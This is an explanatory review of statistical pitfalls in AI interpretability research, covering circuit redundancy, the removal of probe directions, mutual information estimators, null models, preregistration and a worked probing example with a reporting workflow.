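The direction of patching matters as well. Suppose X is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either A or B alone in the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1, so each node seems to explain the whole behaviour. Corrupting either one alone in the clean run changes nothing, so each node seems irrelevant. All four measurements are correct, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the effect of patching a component, which has a definite value, from the claim that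 the mechanism is located there, which may not be definitely true or false. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

There is some evidence of redundancy in real models. When Shi and colleagues disabled the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, the rest of the model still carried information about the task, so the circuit failed their independence test. Redundancy could also explain why the two Llama circuits that shared three edges made errors equally often. Mahale cites another 2026 study, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation.

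Mahale tested this explanation by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but most of that agreement was what their overall accuracy would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

and was only 0.015, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the circuits were interchangeable copies of one mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same sentences.

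The least accurate groups of circuits got about 51% of sentences right, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that do not perform the task cannot be alternative ways of performing it, so the differences among them are better explained by estimation error, or by the use of ablations that amount to different tasks. This is evidence against simple redundancy among the circuits that the searches found, but not against redundancy in GPT-2 as a whole.

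More data can help separate these explanations. As the number of inputs grows, estimation error should shrink, but real redundancy should remain, with each circuit still reproducing the model's answers. Neither Mahale nor Méloux and colleagues report how the overlap changes with dataset size. Méloux and colleagues say that circuit instability is consistent with the existence of several valid explanations but does not prove it.

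### Removing one direction

Redundancy also undermines a common follow-up to probing. A researcher trains a linear probe to read some property from a layer, removes the direction that the probe uses, and checks whether the network can still do its task. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Researchers often conclude that the network needed the property if performance drops, and that the network did not use it if performance does not drop. Both conclusions assume that the property was removed.

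Jiang tested the assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations. The experiments used five types of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting how many brackets are open. After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. Performance collapses if the later layers use the first copy, but doesn't change if they use the second. The property is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

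Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. Damage is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network loses. On the first two tasks, removing one direction had caused at most 4.9% damage, so the representations had seemed irrelevant. Removing the whole set caused 78% to 98% damage in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions caused at most 4%.

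For the bracket task, 100 directions are most of a 128-unit layer, and removing 100 random ones was also very damaging. The contrast was clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% when Jiang removed the probes' directions and 4% when Jiang removed random ones.

Two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89% on the odd-or-even task, compared with 1% to 2% for random directions. But the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs on such models before Jiang reached the limit of 256 directions. The results also varied widely between runs. A property that no linear probe can read may still survive in nonlinear form. The random directions were equal in number to the others but may have carried a different amount of the activations' variance, which could explain part of the gap.

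One run gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions from a small Mamba network, a new probe performed close to chance, but the network still distinguished odd from even as well as before. An unchanged score after removing only one direction is much weaker evidence that a network does not need a linear representation at a given layer.

The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where removing the probe's direction will do the most damage. For the bracket task in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the model's accuracy fell by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. Each test removed a single direction, so the results show how sensitive a layer is to that change, not where the network does the counting.

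## Checks that would have caught these errors, and their limits

Researchers could have caught most of these errors with checks that take little compute compared with training a language model. No single check is enough, because each has its own assumptions and settings.

### Name the quantity and check that it exists

Before measuring anything, a researcher can write down the estimand, the inputs it covers and the reasons to think it has one finite value. This takes no computing time and would have exposed the main problem with the compression claim, which is that the true information in a deterministic network is infinite or, when finite, usually constant.

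For explanations such as circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the estimand into three choices: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If several circuits answer every question perfectly, asking more questions can break the tie, but asking fewer cannot and may add more circuits to it. In the paper's two-node network, testing what happens when A is forced to 1 and when B is forced to 1 leaves only the circuit that contains both nodes.

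Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims should also state their assumptions. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, assume that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. This assumption is hard to test even when stated, because nobody can list every possible pathway in a large network. A finite quantity can also be impossible to estimate from the available samples, as Nothnagel and Geiger showed for wide binary layers.

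### Test the estimator where the answer is known

Researchers can make test data for mutual information estimators by taking two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, which share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, and passing each through a reversible function. This makes the data harder to analyse but leaves the mutual information unchanged. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public testing platform based on such distributions, and its 40 datasets became the standard test. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to images, for instance by drawing two related brightness levels and choosing an image to match each.

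Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every setting. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than neural bounds such as MINE. The neural bounds needed only about 500 samples when the true mutual information was low, but could not estimate high values. Estimators based on diffusion models estimated high values better but needed more data, and overestimated when they had too little. *MIST* (2025) also reports that recent estimators had difficulty outperforming a classical nearest-neighbour method on small samples.

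The test data should match the real data in sample size and dimension. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that earlier tests often gave a neural estimator fresh data at every training step, which hides overfitting. They tested finite samples of paired 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. The estimate was accurate with 256 samples when that information came from 10 underlying variables, but when it came from 100, the estimator recovered only part of it from about 100,000 samples. Matching the sample size and dimension is therefore not enough, and a researcher rarely knows in advance how many variables underlie a layer's activations.

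For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits. They swapped activations between inputs in both the network and the intended circuit, and penalised any difference in the results. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. On 16 of these models, the simplest gradient approximation for finding circuits performed poorly, while a refined version was competitive with the best method. Anyone planning to use the simple approximation on GPT-2 could have found this out first by testing it on these models. But each model performs only one task, and the training discourages the backup pathways that make circuits in real models ambiguous.

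Similar tests exist for sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known features, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses them to check whether popular scores rise with true quality. Testing on such data would have shown researchers that explained variance does not prove the features were recovered, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues later did. Even when the true features are known, recovery can be scored in more than one way. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the sparsity that best recovers the features' directions differs from the one that best recovers when they are active.

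### Use a second estimator and show the whole curve

A second estimator can usually reuse the saved activations, so adding one mostly takes the analyst's time. It helps only if it doesn't rely on the assumption in doubt. The three estimators that agreed on compression in tanh networks all fixed a scale for differences between activations, so their agreement was weak evidence of compression.

Sweeping an estimator's setting can reveal whether a finding depends on it, without requiring a new method. For binned information, a researcher can show how the result changes from a single bin to bins fine enough to separate every input. The soft-entropy study of OLMo2 did not include a temperature sweep.

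Varying the sample size is also a useful check. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, estimate the information in each part and average the results, for γ from 1 to 10. If the averages lie on a straight line, they extend it to γ = 0, which represents unlimited data. If not, they report that the estimate failed.

Bâ's insurance example shows why this works. The true information was 0.0097 nats and the expected bias with 100 policyholders was 0.03, so the expected estimate is 0.0397. Halving the data doubles the bias and raises the expected estimate to 0.0697. The line through these two estimates reaches the true value, 0.0097, at γ = 0. In a test on 16,384 pairs of noisy images that shared only their digit, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The method corrects only for bias that shrinks with more data, so it would not have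 caught the problem in the 2017 compression experiment, which already included every possible input.

### How a null can mislead

A good null model keeps everything except the claimed structure. Testing against one can take very little compute. The predictions of a least-squares probe are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the same matrix can be reused for every shuffle of the labels. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 texts and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Refitting every probe would mean training about 125,000 of them. This shortcut does not work for logistic probes.

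Comparisons with randomised networks would have caught the overinterpretation of sentiment probes on BERT and of readable autoencoder features. But a control that removes too much structure is easy to beat. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict correctness in medical question answering. The probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that they detect correctness rather than spurious structure. But shuffling also breaks any link between correctness and topic or wording, so a probe that relied on those would fall to chance too. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), on models of brain recordings, notes that such a test does not rule out confounding.

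The medical study also shows why the null distribution has to include every selection step. With shuffled labels, the best layer scored as high as 0.622, so a researcher who reports the best layer's score should compare it with the best layer's score under each shuffle.

Other nulls can hardly give an informative result. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) had the language model Claude read the weights of small networks. One control reordered the hidden units, which leaves a network's function unchanged, to see whether Claude's reading changed. This control turned out to be close to trivial for Claude, so passing it was weak evidence. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used a permutation test on four directions in two groups of two. Only three such groupings are possible, so the p-value could not fall below 1/3. It was 1/3 for all four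 language models, although the measured effects were large.

Two reasonable nulls can also give different results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether language models depended on a direction linked to a particular cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing that direction had a larger effect than removing directions matched to the activations' covariance, but removing directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced most of the effect. In a test that swapped activations, the nulls had almost no effect, but this could be because every null edit was less than half as large as the real one.

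How researchers combine null scores can also mislead. Calibrating the highest of many CKA scores removed a trend that remained in fixed layers. Pooling circuits of all sizes made random circuits look more stable than discovered ones.

### Measure the variation, and the smallest effect the test can detect

Resampling saved activations takes much less compute than retraining a whole network, but in either case the researcher has to resample independent units. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed many tokens from each chain of written reasoning. They put all of a question's tokens in either the training set or the test set, because tokens from one chain are strongly correlated.

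Null models also vary. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared how well models trained on stories, models trained on code and models with random weights matched brain recordings. On one set of recordings, the story models scored 0.057 above the random models and 0.053 above the code models. These differences are almost equal, but the first was far less certain: after correction for twelve tests, its p-value was 0.145, compared with 0.0000002 for the second. A comparison with a single random network would not have shown this uncertainty.

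Failing to find an effect means little if the test was too weak to detect it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses variation between training runs as the null for changes caused by fine-tuning. On ordinary text, fine-tuning changed one score by 0.025. On a set of tool-use prompts, the smallest detectable change was 0.081, and the test failed to detect known fine-tuning.

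These methods would have revealed the unstable circuits and autoencoder scores, but not the binning artifact, which appeared in all 50 of the original networks.

### Fix the plan, or run every plan

Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis before they see the results. Mahale fixed the thresholds and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, then logged every deviation. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) fixed its null in advance. It generated 59 random directions and recorded a digital fingerprint of them before opening the test data, so inconvenient directions could not be discarded later. A fixed plan would have prevented the switch from CKA to neighbour overlap in the Platonic study, or at least marked the new measure as exploratory.

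A preregistered plan can still commit researchers to a poor comparison. Mahale preregistered the pooled comparison with random circuits, and only a later breakdown by size showed that it was misleading.

A multiverse analysis takes more work, but it avoids relying on a single plan. Mahale proposed accepting a conclusion for official documentation only if it holds in at least 80%, 90% or 95% of analyses, depending on how much disagreement the reader will tolerate. The most common conclusion about GPT-2's circuit held in 41% of analyses. These percentages depend on which options the analyst included, so they are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. For this reason, Mahale did not calculate p-values across the grid of analyses.

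### Change the network and see what happens

Interventions can show that a network responds to a direction found by a probe. They would have caught many mistaken claims that a network uses information because a probe can decode it. They usually require one extra run of the network per input and setting.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, combined this check with several others. In six models with up to 49 billion parameters, they found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. They repeated the measurement with ten random samples of prompts, reported results for every layer and compared them with results for random directions. The direction carried almost no information about whether a model would mention being tested, with mutual information within about 0.006 nats of the random baseline. Yet in the four models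 they steered, pushing activations along the direction could increase such mentions. An intervention can therefore reveal an influence that is barely detectable in normal operation. Large pushes sometimes produced empty responses, a sign that the model was no longer working normally.

Some interventions also add information that the network did not have. Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85% by rotating one activation vector towards a direction made for each question. They built these directions by checking which activations led to the correct answer. Using one average direction per task left accuracy at 46%, even though a linear probe could distinguish the helpful activations in every task. So the probe's success did not imply that a shared direction would help the model answer.

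Removing a direction may not remove the property, which can survive elsewhere. Jiang first checked the probes by shuffling the labels ten times across three training seeds, and the control probes stayed at chance. The original probes were sound, so only training new probes after the removal could expose the error.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that layer 6 of a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The sentences begin with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", and a probe reads the last token before the verb. The numbers below from the trained and random models are made up.

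The claim is too vague to test, so the researcher defines an estimand: the increase in a linear probe's accuracy at this layer due to training the model's blocks, when the probe is trained on 8,000 sentences and tested on new nouns. This increase is finite, and the researcher can estimate it directly.

To test the probe, the researcher replaces the layer's 768 activations with Gaussian noise in which the means of the two classes are two standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier would then be right 84% of the time. By a standard formula, a least-squares probe should reach only 75% with 2,000 training sentences but about 82% with 8,000, so the larger sample is adequate for a signal this strong.

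The researcher then trains a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer. For the null, they keep the trained embeddings, give the blocks new random weights 20 times, and repeat the whole procedure each time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained | 91% | 93% |
| Random blocks, average | 70% | 74% |
| Random blocks, highest of 20 | 73% | 78% |

No null model scores as high as the trained model on either probe, so p is 1/21, or 0.048, for each probe. This is enough if the researcher decided in advance that both probes must pass. If a pass on either probe would have counted as a success, each should pass at 0.025, which needs at least 39 null models. If the researcher picked layer 6 because it scored highest, they must also use the highest-scoring layer of every null model.

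Many sentences share nouns, so the researcher resamples nouns instead of sentences, and finds that the linear probe's advantage of 21 points has an interval of 18 to 24. They also plot the accuracy for every layer and for several penalties on the probe's weights. The results would justify this wording:

"For sentences of this form with unfamiliar nouns, a linear probe on layer 6 predicts whether the subject is singular or plural with 91% accuracy, 21 points higher than when the blocks have random weights (p = 0.048, 20 null models)."

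Probe results would not justify saying that layer 6 computes the subject's grammatical number or that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher could move the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the next verb changes from "are" to "is" much more often than after equally large moves in random directions. Even a positive result would show only that this direction influences the verb, not that it is the model's only representation of number.

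### A reporting workflow and the objections to it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines many of these checks into a workflow:

1. State the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions to answer, the explanations allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report the error that remains with the chosen explanation.
3. Determine whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all of them if it supports several.
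4. Give the uncertainty over seeds, data and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with explicit null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

Most of this workflow requires no retraining, and shuffling labels or randomising one block takes little compute even for large models. The workflow makes it visible when a researcher chooses questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it does not prevent that choice.

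The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are statistical. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without more statistics. The reply is persuasive for probes and autoencoders, but in the Othello case the decisive improvement was a better choice of labels.

Others say that explanations should be judged by their usefulness. The paper accepts usefulness as a goal but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null to compare against. *Pando* (2026) includes one by training models to follow a known decision tree and scoring interpretability tools by how much they improve predictions of the model's behaviour compared with methods that see only inputs and outputs.

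The workflow exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This addresses another objection researchers may raise, that formal requirements would stifle exploration. The exemption is sensible as long as researchers test a hypothesis on new data before reporting it as a finding.

### How far practice has changed

For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. Its answers matched human answers in 22 of 25 checks. The group also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 38% used sanity checks, 24% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's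 quality. The survey is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims or a test that could falsify them, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose the papers deliberately, so these figures do not estimate how common the problem is. They report the same lack of dedicated sections in 30 papers, but their coders saw only the abstracts and basic details, so they could not check the full texts.

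The 2026 studies of evaluation awareness, written reasoning and tool use show that researchers can run such checks on current open models, but not how many researchers do. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed missing baselines, incompatible metrics and sensitivity to seemingly irrelevant choices among the field's problems. They propose testing each method on five dimensions together, including stability and causal validity.

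*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written circuit explanation provides evidence for each item on a list of guidelines. The tool can find a missing control quickly, but it checks only the explanation, so it cannot verify that a reported control was good or that the reported numbers are right.
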